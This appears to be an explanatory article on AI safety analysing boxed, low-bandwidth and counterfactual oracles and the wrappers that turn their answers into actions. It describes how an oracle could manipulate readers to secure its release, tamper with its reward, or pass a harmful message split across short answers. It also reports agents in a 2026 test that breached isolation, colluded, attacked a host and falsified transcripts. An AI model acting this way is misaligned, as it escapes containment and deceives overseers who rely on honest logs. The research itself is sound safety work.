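# Counterfactual, low-bandwidth and boxed oracles when their answers drive actions

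## What an oracle is, and how its answers become actions

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. Researchers became interested in oracles as a way to use a system much more intelligent than its makers while keeping its influence on the world small. A person might ask how a drug will behave in the body, or what a share will cost in March, and then decide what to do with the answer. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

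An oracle can affect the world through its answers because people and programs act on them. A forecast can lead investors to buy or sell, and a program can pass an answer straight to a machine before anyone has read it. Three proposals aim to prevent a powerful oracle from steering the world this way. A boxed oracle is cut off from everything except a single answer channel. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers fixed in advance. A counterfactual oracle, an idea of the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, earns reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. The safety arguments for all three mostly concern a person who asks a question and reads the reply. It is less clear how much of them holds once a person or program acts on the answer, observes the result and asks again.

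### Early history

In *Thinking inside the box*, an early long treatment of oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed the available methods of controlling an oracle and found problems with them. They thought an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still dangerous.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares oracles with two types of system that act, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range objectives by itself. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for a reading group, reports Bostrom's view that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. An oracle's owner, for example, could ask for blueprints and then build what they describe. Bostrom still saw some point in the distinction because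 the types represent different approaches to control. Someone who plans to lock a genie up physically might do better to deny it actions altogether and ask it for blueprints.

Bostrom also left open whether an oracle would be a tool with nothing much like goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Grace quotes an old argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, against relying on the first possibility. Yudkowsky argues that to answer hard questions, a system must decide what to find out and how to think, and must pick one good answer from an enormous number of bad ones. In his view, this already takes a powerful optimisation process, and question-answering only looks goal-free because people don't see the effort behind it.

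### Rewards and episodes

The formal work on oracles assumes that an oracle is an agent that maximises reward. The reward is a number the oracle gets for an answer, and an episode is the period over which one answer is rewarded. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of an oracle that must name the company whose shares will do best over the coming week. Its operators read the answer and can act on it. At the end of the week, they rank the companies and reward the oracle on a scale from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. If there are ten companies and the oracle named the one that came third, its reward is (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. The episode then ends. An episodic oracle is myopic, which means that it chooses each answer only for the reward in the current episode.

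But a week is long enough for the answer to affect the result. If investors hear the name and buy, the price goes up, and the oracle has partly produced the result that earns its reward. In another example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle published nothing. If the oracle publishes a forecast, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people responded to it.

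Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle that loses reward for any error after publication does best by announcing 10.5, which raises the company's profit by three quarters. The oracle doesn't need to deceive anyone or care about the company, because the scoring rewards a self-fulfilling forecast. A myopic oracle has as much reason to announce 10.5 as any other oracle.

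### The release model

Armstrong and O'Rourke worry most about a more hostile kind of steering, in which the oracle uses its answers to escape. They model it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The process begins just after a human has asked a question. The oracle picks one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ mostly lead to an end state, with a reward that depends on the answer. The output e leads to the oracle's release, which brings the maximum possible reward, strictly more than any other outcome, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses e.

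Like any other answer, the output e is a string of text sent through the one permitted channel. The oracle might use it to trick, bribe or blackmail its readers, or to feign benevolence. The output might also look entirely innocent but set off a chain of events that ends in the oracle's release. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke think even a perfect box does not solve the problem.

They acknowledge how pessimistic the model is. Nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily an answer can manipulate a person, so they treat the oracle as arbitrarily superintelligent, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. That seems a fair way to test a design, but the model gives no estimate of how likely an escape is, because they assume that e exists.

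The other assumption, that release brings the highest reward, matters just as much. Suppose the best honest answer gets a reward of 0.95, a failed escape gets 0 and a successful one gets 1, the top of the ordinary scale. Trying to escape then raises the oracle's expected reward only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent. If an escaped oracle can set its own reward and gives itself 100, that threshold falls to 0.95 per cent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) call this kind of cheating reward tampering, and argue that where it is feasible, tampering together with self-preservation is the optimal strategy for maximising reward.

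The low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers, breaks the first assumption because e is not on the list. The counterfactual oracle can still give e as an answer but gains nothing by doing so.

### Four kinds of wrapper

In the release model, an ordinary answer leads to an end state, where nothing further happens. Outside the model, someone usually acts on the answer. A wrapper is the person or program that turns an oracle's answers into actions, observes the results and asks again. A run is one sequence of question, answer, action and observation, repeated by a wrapper. In a warning about misuse, Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could build a wrapper around a system that has no goals, by asking it what one should do to achieve some goal and continually feeding it the observations that follow from each action. The wrapper and the oracle together are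 an agent, even though the oracle itself is unchanged.

A run may contain hundreds of episodes. An oracle that considers only the current episode has no plan for the run, but the wrapper's questions and the rule that turns answers into actions can still give the run a direction.

The most familiar wrapper is a person who follows advice. This person can refuse, which helps a lot when the advice is plainly bad but less when the flaw is in a detail that a short reply wouldn't mention. Grace makes a similar point about genies that describe their plans beforehand. The future is complicated and a description has to be brief, so it will include the details the listener would object to only if the system can already predict which ones those are. Checking is also slow, and Grace thinks this may be enough to stop well-overseen systems from competing with autonomous ones, especially if the checking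 mostly guards against improbable disasters.

When a script executes each answer, nobody has a chance to refuse it. Ishual, a commenter on LessWrong, gave a simple example of such direct use, in which someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs the code it gives. The person still chooses the question, but nobody judges the code before it goes into the robot.

Other programs list the available actions and ask the oracle to rate each one, for example by its predicted profit or chance of success. A line of code then selects the action with the highest rating, so the oracle only makes forecasts.

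In the remaining form, the program queries the oracle for a prediction of what the human overseer would order in the situation, then carries out the predicted order. Human judgement still affects what happens, but only through the prediction, and the overseer may never hear of the decision.

Acting by prediction already works in simple settings. Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency and optimisation, points to decision transformers. To use one, researchers take a model that predicts recorded play in, for example, Atari games, condition it on the player eventually winning, and play the moves it predicts. The model plays decently without a reward function or any learning during play. But it does not reliably pick the move most likely to bring about the win, because it predicts what a player who eventually wins would do, which can be a different move.

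Present-day language-model agents are an instance of the script. A model writes text, and a surrounding program runs parts of that text as commands, returns the results and calls the model again. By late 2026 this is a common way to use the strongest models, singly or in large teams. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that the world "is demanding and building" agents with goals. Developers often train these models on the outcomes of whole tasks, so the models are not oracles in the strict sense, but the loop around them is the same.

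### The chess-move classifier

If a short program can turn an oracle into an agent, the difference between them may be small. Douglas raised this doubt on LessWrong in 2025, in response to a paper by Bengio and colleagues that proposes a predictor without goals, called Scientist AI. The paper contrasts a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only learns from observations. Douglas objected that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. It becomes a player once someone treats its outputs as moves, even if the model itself stays the same.

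Machine-learning researchers have built almost exactly this for chess. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate positions and moves from 10 million human games, then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To get a player, they added a rule that picks the legal move with the highest predicted value. The network never searches ahead during a game, so its playing strength depends entirely on how good its predictions are.

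Someone replying to Douglas in the same discussion argued instead that a powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. Its outputs must therefore depend on how people will respond. An oracle that meets its specification answers by some criterion such as truth, and its answer stays the same whatever the listener does next. Suppose a chess program rates moves, and its operator decides to play the *lowest*-rated move from now on. A program that chose its ratings to win the game would invert them if it had this information, whereas a classifier would keep giving the same ratings and lose.

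This reply does seem to defeat the strongest version of the objection, that any oracle whose answers people use is as much an agent as any other system. But it excludes self-fulfilling predictions, where the true answer does depend on the listener, as with the company whose profit is 6 or 10.5 depending on what the oracle announces. The reply also covers only the classifier itself. Combined with the rule "play the top-rated move", the classifier wins games of chess even though the network doesn't have winning as a goal.

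Douglas conceded that training away from outcomes pushes a system away from agency, but worried that any consistent causal path from an oracle's outputs to the world might accidentally create some kind of agent, even without a feedback loop. Douglas also doubted that people can easily choose not to build an agent. Ishual thought an oracle would probably be fine if its answers reached the world through some random process, but observed that many people want to use the answers in very obvious ways.

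### Motives and outcomes

Separating two claims resolves much of this disagreement. A motive guarantee is the claim that an oracle gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on the world. An outcome guarantee is the claim that the whole system, including the wrapper, will not cause serious harm. The release model makes the two easy to confuse because release is the only harm it includes, so an oracle with no reason to choose e is safe within the model.

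Suppose a town's water company has 500 possible pumping schedules. Every evening a script queries an oracle for a forecast of the electricity bill under each schedule, then loads the cheapest one. The designers trained the oracle on bills from past years and then stopped training, so no answer it gives now can be rewarded. Suppose also that training left it with no aims of its own. The motive guarantee holds, and the forecasts are accurate. But the cheapest schedule saves electricity by letting the pressure drop after midnight, and people fall ill because dirty groundwater seeps into the mains through cracks in old pipes when the pressure is low.

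A more accurate oracle would not have prevented this, since the forecasts of the bill were right. The harm came from a rule based only on electricity, applied every night without anyone checking the water. Bostrom allowed for this general kind of failure in 2014, noting, in Grace's summary, that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. Either guarantee can hold without the other, since even a scheming oracle does no harm through its answers if its operators destroy them unread.

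So a proof about an oracle's incentives is not enough to show that the system is safe, because safety also depends on which questions the wrapper sends and how it uses the answers. Boxed, low-bandwidth and counterfactual designs must each be assessed on both the oracle's incentives and the wrapper's behaviour, and so must Scientist AI. For Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed predictions never help to select the predictor.

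## Boxed oracles that are given a way to act

A box is meant to cut every causal path from an AI system to the outside world except the channel that carries its answers, which must stay open for the oracle to be useful. Unplugging the network cable removes only the most obvious path. A computer also affects its surroundings through the power it draws, the radio noise it emits, the traces it leaves on a disk and the people who look after it.

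### Containment as a security problem

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, approached boxing as a branch of computer security. They considered developers who must test a system before they understand its abilities and motives, when even tests to find out whether testing is safe may be unsafe. A container has to block unintended channels in and out, and protect the logs so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation it really performed. Developers must be able to shut the system down when a monitor detects something odd, and to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Experiments that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, must not be able to communicate with each other.

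An air gap, which means physically disconnecting the computer from all networks, meets only part of this list, because it doesn't secure the logs, the monitors or the hardware. The three researchers didn't trust any single piece of software either. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they searched a public database of security flaws and found recent critical vulnerabilities in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at. They recommended layers of different kinds of barriers, so that one bug isn't enough for the AI to escape, and alarms to detect an escape in progress.

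Light containment, as Babcock and colleagues call it, is about as much trouble as adopting a software library, while heavy containment severely limits a system's usefulness, for example by allowing only a few yes-or-no answers. They expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment. They also described containment as a tool for testing, not a long-term solution. Therefore, they did not design it for an oracle whose wrapper acts on its answers every day.

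### An operator inside the box

The reader of a boxed oracle normally sits outside the box, so an answer can start to affect the world as soon as somebody reads it, possibly long before the oracle gets its reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) put the reader inside the box. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is the strongest formal case for boxing.

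A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer that runs BoMAI. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types text back and enters a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, which make up an episode. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer first ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

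BoMAI chooses its text only to maximise the reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for that episode have been given. The safety argument depends on this order of events, because it means that no change to the outside world can raise the reward BoMAI is maximising, so BoMAI has no reason to seek influence there. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious. They state explicitly that the operator is not a safety measure and is there to judge work that no program could score, such as a research proposal.

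They also sketched the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a Faraday cage around it, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up with the operator inside. They thought a nation or a large company could afford this. But the design only limits how many bits the operator can send out during an episode.

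### The theorem and its assumptions

Influence over the outside world is useless to BoMAI, as argued above, but BoMAI still has to learn this. It starts with an enormous collection of world-models, programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward will follow, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode it adopts the most probable model and follows the plan with the highest expected reward under that model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and these episodes become rarer as BoMAI expects to learn less from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that it starts by assigning nonzero probability to both the true world-model and the true model of how the mentor chooses actions.

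But two models can both fit everything BoMAI has seen and still make different predictions about what would happen if it tried something new. Suppose the first model treats the number the operator enters as the reward, while the second uses the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. Both fit the data perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that adopted the second model might try to trick the operator into having the memory altered after the operator leaves the room.

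To rule out such models, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory. A model may use unlimited memory to work out what happens between episodes, but only ℓ cells while it predicts events during one, and its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, each extra cell makes the prior ten times smaller. An accurate model can treat the outside world as unchanging until the door opens. A model in which BoMAI's text changes the world and the world then changes the reward has to work out those changes before outputting the reward, which should take more cells. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also penalises the number of internal states in a model, because doubling the states is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

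Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. Writing νᵢ for the model BoMAI adopts in episode i, their safety theorem is:

lim (β → 0) P[there is an i₀ such that νᵢ is benign for every i > i₀] = 1

As the memory penalty becomes more severe, it becomes almost certain that BoMAI will eventually stop adopting models that are not benign. After enough episodes, the adopted model accurately predicts the results of BoMAI's actual actions. If the penalty is severe enough, the model also very probably uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that, so the adopted model must be benign.

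The evidence for this assumption is thin, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled it. They took ten environments from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of programs that play simple games and control simulated robots. For each environment, they found the narrowest neural network among the programs with above-median scores. Environments with more variables tended to need wider networks. A pendulum with 3 variables needed 8 units, and a walking robot with 24 needed 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600, so width seems to reflect a task's difficulty as well as its number of variables. They found no existing data on the more specific question behind the assumption, which is whether it takes extra memory to model a room plus the world around it.

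A severe penalty also loosens the proven limit on how often BoMAI consults its mentor, because it lowers the true model's prior weight. If the true model takes 100 cells, halving β divides that weight by 2¹⁰⁰ relative to a model that needs no memory.

The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before i₀. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there, but they admit that this argument is informal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, won a $120 prize for an objection in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about the work. He pointed out that a short program could simulate aliens who predict BoMAI's observations accurately. If BoMAI adopted such a program as its world-model, the simulated aliens could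 influence what it does, possibly long before i₀.

BoMAI would also need far more computing power than any computer has, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Its myopia is built into the algorithm, which doesn't settle whether training would make a real system myopic.

### Acting after the door opens

The design allows a wrapper, because the operator can leave the room with BoMAI's text and act on it. Suppose a railway company wants a winter timetable. An official spends an afternoon in the room, reads BoMAI's proposal, enters a reward of 0.8 and opens the door. The railway then runs the timetable for three months. BoMAI might have been able to write another timetable that looked equally good and would also have led the railway to buy BoMAI more computers. That timetable would also have earned 0.8, so the computers would have added nothing to the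 reward.

In January the official returns with the passenger figures and asks for improvements, which starts a new episode. The first timetable affected those figures, which in turn affect the questions BoMAI now gets. But BoMAI gave no weight to later rewards when it wrote that timetable. The motive guarantee can therefore hold over any number of episodes, as long as the operator enters each reward before the door opens and nobody changes it afterwards.

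If the official waits until spring and bases the first reward on passenger numbers, the guarantee no longer holds, because BoMAI would then gain from anything that fills the trains, including things the railway would never have approved. So the official has to judge the timetable on paper. This gives BoMAI an incentive to convince the official, and to be correct only to the extent that the official can tell the difference.

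Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against a proposal. They also describe a variant in which two agents in the room argue opposite sides and both lose if the door opens early. They don't consider a convincing but wrong answer dangerous, because people can find the fault and try again. That is reasonable while the operator only reads the answers. But if the timetable leaves too little time to clear ice from the tracks, and the official didn't think to ask about ice, the railway won't discover the fault until it runs the trains.

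Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about myopic systems in general, in a comment on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. He argues that if people want such a system to design an advanced machine, the design must serve a purpose that extends over time and have good effects far from where it starts. In his view, it then makes no difference whether the process that produced the design was internally myopic. A myopic system could still satisfy the motive guarantee without satisfying the outcome guarantee.

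The choice of wrapper also affects whether the operator can defeat blackmail. BoMAI could demand a high reward and threaten damage outside the room, and since its reward doesn't depend on what happens there, it would have no reason to disarm the threat. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator can always defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. A script that executes BoMAI's text as soon as the door opens would remove that option.

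### Acting before the reward arrives

Now suppose the railway gives BoMAI a tool that can send passengers a questionnaire about the draft timetable during the episode, and the official bases the reward on their average rating. An honest questionnaire gets an average of 6 out of 10, for a reward of 0.6, while one that falsely promises cheaper fares gets a 9, for a reward of 0.9. BoMAI gains 0.3 by misleading people outside the room, whom the false promise would not have reached if the room were sealed. Myopia doesn't prevent this, because BoMAI gets the extra reward within the current episode.

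The theorem doesn't help here either. In the true world-model, BoMAI's text now affects passengers and passengers affect the reward, so the true model is not benign. The Space Requirements Assumption fails, and the more accurately BoMAI learns, the better it can exploit the passengers. If the tool could run code on other computers, BoMAI might also be able to reach the machine that stores the reward.

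Information that only flows into the room does less damage. An outdoor thermometer could send in readings without giving BoMAI any new incentive, since nothing BoMAI writes can change the weather. The proof would still be somewhat weaker, because an accurate model would have to use memory to track the weather during the episode, which narrows the gap that the memory penalty relies on. A web search is riskier because the query leaves the room and other people's computers respond to it. Copying a library into the room beforehand avoids the need to send queries out.

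Current language-model agents make such tool calls throughout a task. To keep BoMAI's motive guarantee, a developer would have to treat every command as a separate episode and enter its reward before running it. A task of a hundred commands would need a hundred judgements, each made before anyone could see whether the command worked. This seems a major drawback for anyone who wants an agent because it can learn from results.

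### Isolated agents that communicated

BoMAI's guarantee also depends on the box staying secure. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

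The finding bears most directly on isolation. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had required that simultaneous experiments be kept separate, and had predicted that systems under test would try to pass and to take control of the test environment. Their requirement for trustworthy logs was also not fully met. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the material, so the figures are approximate, but the breach itself is not in doubt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments with current systems.

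The incident is not a counterexample to the BoMAI theorem, because the agents were not confined as BoMAI is. They could act on other systems before submitting their work for scoring, much as BoMAI could with the questionnaire. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. We should expect this kind of behaviour when actions outside the box can still improve a score.

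It also bears on independence between instances, which matters when more than one BoMAI is running. Suppose there is a leak between two rooms, and the episode lasts until five o'clock in room A and until noon in room B. The system in A passes a message to the system in B, which shows it to B's operator, who leaves at noon and acts on it. The effects then have five hours to come back through the leak and raise the reward in A. Both operators have followed the rule about the door, but A's text has still affected the outside world before A's reward was final.

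A strictly myopic system in room B would pass the message on only if doing so got it something before noon, such as help with its own task. The agents in July were less strictly myopic, and some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the group.

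## Low-bandwidth oracles asked many times

BoMAI's reward is final before anyone outside the room can act on its text. A low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded only after people have read its answer, acted on it and seen what happened, so it can gain from the effects of its answer within the episode. The design therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the oracle's motives, and its safety depends on how little the oracle can say.

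In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the operators draw up a list L of allowed answers before they ask the question, and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. The most extreme list contains only "yes" and "no". Operators who want more general answers can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow every message shorter than K. The list also partly specifies the question. If it contains company names and the reward depends on their share prices, nobody has to put the question into words.

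Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on an episodic reward. An oracle that cared about later episodes could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

A wrapper that turns answers into actions makes it harder to decide which answers belong on the list. Reading the number 17 harms nobody, but if a script uses that answer to select setting 17 on a chemical plant's control panel, the operators also have to vet the setting for every state the plant might be in when the answer arrives.

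### Answers that come true because people hear them

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. He describes a low-bandwidth oracle's answer as a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people read it, but argues that a short list restricts the damage. Some questions are also much less exposed to the problem than others. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend those that are "top answer preserving". They add to L a blank answer ∅, which means that the oracle gives no output, and write R(o′) for the reward that answer o′ would earn. The condition is:

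argmax (o′ ∈ L) E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax (o′ ∈ L) E[R(o′)]

The answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent must also be the one that scores best when people hear what the oracle says. Publishing the answer may change anything else.

Suppose that over a silent week the shares of three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, would rise by 8, 5 and 2 per cent. If a recommendation from the oracle adds 2 points, Birch reaches only 7 per cent, which is still below Ash's 8. Ash is the best answer with or without publicity, so the condition holds. If a recommendation adds 4 points, Birch reaches 9 per cent and beats Ash whenever the oracle names it. At 7 points, even Cedar beats Ash when named. The oracle can then name any of the three and earn the full reward, so the scoring gives it no reason to prefer one over another. An oracle with a leftover preference from its training could follow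 that preference without losing any reward.

A good question can become a bad one when it is asked repeatedly. If investors profit from the first ten recommendations, more of them will follow the eleventh, and the effect of being named may grow from 2 points to 7. The operators would have to recheck the condition before every question, which requires knowing what would have happened if the oracle had given no answer.

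One contest entry avoids the problem by hiding the oracle's answer until people have graded it. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge each would yield. A program picks three of them at random, people carry them out without knowing their ranks, and experts then rank the three results. The oracle scores only if its order agrees with the experts'. Afterwards the program reveals the oracle's top ten. The score is already fixed by then, so the oracle gains nothing from the effect of revealing those ten experiments. The drawback is that people must carry out three experiments picked at random from a million. Identifying ten experiments out of a million also takes about 178 bits, which is a lot for a "low-bandwidth" oracle.

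### Two safe answers, one dangerous pair

Even if every answer in L is safe, L × L, the set of all pairs of those answers, may not be. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't grade the first half until they have the second, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message. A reader who combines the halves then releases both oracles, which both collect a much higher reward than an honest answer would have earned.

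Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to grade the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second, so that the first has nothing to gain from what the second says. This works only for questions whose parts people can check separately. Suppose a plumber is looking for a burst pipe in a tower with 32 floors and 32 rooms on each floor. One oracle names the floor, the plumber shuts off the water there, and the leak stops. The operators can reward that answer and ask another oracle for the room. They couldn't split up the search for a lock's combination this way, even if there were also only 1,024 possibilities, because they can't test half of a combination by itself.

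A wrapper that acts on each answer and observes the result before asking again follows this remedy only if the observation is enough to grade the answer. In many tasks, the result people care about comes at the end of the run, so they have to grade each step by estimating how much it helped.

### What 200 answers add up to

A run of 200 answers of 5 bits each carries up to 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, which is about one long sentence. If the shortest harmful message is 100 bits long, twenty answers can carry it. No one could vet every combination of the 200 answers, since there are 32²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

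Short answers can achieve a lot without forming a message, as in chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one takes roughly 5 bits. Anyone vetting the list would approve every move, since none of them hurts anyone. Yet 40 well-chosen moves, about 205 bits in all, will beat any human player.

Even one or two answers can be enough to change the result. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of the chess program Stockfish play each other at the level of a human just past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy told White what to play on a few moves per game. White averaged 0.515 points per game without help (a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5), 0.705 with one well-timed move and 0.822 with two. Five moves of advice at random moments raised the average only to 0.585.

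The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the advice. Five randomly timed chess moves carry about 26 bits. Two moves at moments the oracle chooses carry about 20, with roughly 10 for the moves themselves and 10 for the choice of two moments in a 40-move game. An oracle that may decide when to speak also conveys information by staying silent, so its operators should count a blank response as one of the possible answers.

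Keren also compared two rules for when to intervene, which helps distinguish an oracle that plans across answers from a myopic one. Under the planning rule, which produced the scores of 0.705 and 0.822, the oracle weighs the gain from speaking now against the expected gain from waiting. Under the local rule, it speaks whenever the strong program's move would improve the estimated value of the position by more than a fixed amount. The local rule scored 0.656 with one move and 0.762 with two, about 74 and 80 per cent of the planning rule's improvement. It does well because the estimated value of a position is already a forecast of how the game will end, and because Keren tuned the thresholds on the final results of many games.

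An oracle that plans across answers could give up reward on the first 199 of 200 answers to complete a harmful message with the last. A myopic oracle, which considers only the reward for its current answer, would never start such a message, because the early parts earn nothing. But a myopic oracle will still win a chess game if someone grades each move by the estimated value of the resulting position. Its answers work toward one result because the same standard selects all of them, so the people who choose the standard also choose that result, perhaps without noticing.

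Suppose a script on a farm asks a myopic oracle every morning for one of 32 valve settings, and rewards it every evening according to how moist the soil is. Any setting is harmless for a day. But in a dry year, the setting that draws the most water from the well always scores best, so the oracle picks it 200 days in a row and the well runs dry. The oracle didn't plan to empty the well, and a limit on the number of bits would not have prevented it, because the answers were predictable after the first week and carried almost no information from then on.

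### How much control a bit can buy

Counting bits still gives a limit on some kinds of steering. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* defines the power of an optimisation process by how unlikely a random choice would be to do as well. If a random choice would do as well one time in 1,024, the process supplied 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd proved a limit on what observation adds to control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system. They measure success by the fall in entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the system's state. In the form they give in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the bound is:

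ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that the observing controller removes, and ΔH_open^max is the most that a blind controller could remove from the most favorable starting distribution of states. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, or the number of bits the controller has about the system. Each observed bit can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

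Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after a flip. A controller that sees the switch can make sure it ends at 0 by flipping it whenever it is at 1, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the observation removes only about 0.53 bits.

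The theorem applies to an oracle if we treat the wrapper as the controller and the oracle's answer as its only observation. A 5-bit answer carries at most 5 bits of information about the world, so the wrapper can use it to remove at most 5 bits of uncertainty beyond the blind baseline. The theorem covers a single step of control. Over a run, any information the wrapper has stored from earlier answers or observed directly also counts.

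We can infer little about harm from this. Entropy measures how wide the range of outcomes is, and a narrow range can be good or terrible. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy. The blind baseline can also be enormous, because many machines produce large effects in response to a small signal, such as a single bit that determines whether a dam opens its gates.

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, looked for a similar limit on steering. He measured control by how much of an arbitrary goal a system can impose on the outcome, and conjectured that observing n bits adds at most n bits of control. A counterexample is a machine that obeys any million-bit instruction sent with the right 50-bit password. Someone who knows the password gets all million bits through, while someone who has to guess it gets about a billionth of a bit through on average.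 An oracle could reveal the password in ten 5-bit answers.

The example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, whose baseline gives the blind controller its most favourable starting point, including one where the password happens to be known. But it means the wrapper's access matters more than the length of the list, because a wrapper that can log in to a bank or a power station may need only a short answer.

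Wentworth's post *Do-Divergence* has a bound that is easier to use. It compares the outcomes a system reaches with those it would reach if it took the same mix of actions without looking:

D_KL(outcomes with observation ‖ outcomes without) ≤ I(A; O)

The left side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far apart the two distributions are. The right side is the mutual information between actions A and observations O. The post's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. Blind sorting would leave each molecule equally likely to be on either side, so getting all n molecules onto the right side takes at least n bits of information about them. For an oracle, the bound implies that if a wrapper can guarantee an outcome using one 5-bit answer, the same actions taken blindly would produce that outcome at least one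 time in 32.

The same kind of counting gives a limit on the risk from an oracle that chooses from a list of 32 answers. A random pick would match the oracle's choice one time in 32, so the oracle can make a disaster at most 32 times as likely as random picking would. This holds whatever the oracle's goals and however capable it is, which seems to me the best argument for low bandwidth.

The protection weakens quickly with repetition because each answer multiplies the maximum risk by 32. Suppose random answers would lead to disaster one time in a trillion, however many are given. One chosen answer raises the risk to at most 32 in a trillion. After eight chosen answers, the factor is 32⁸, about 1.1 trillion, so the rule no longer excludes even certain disaster.

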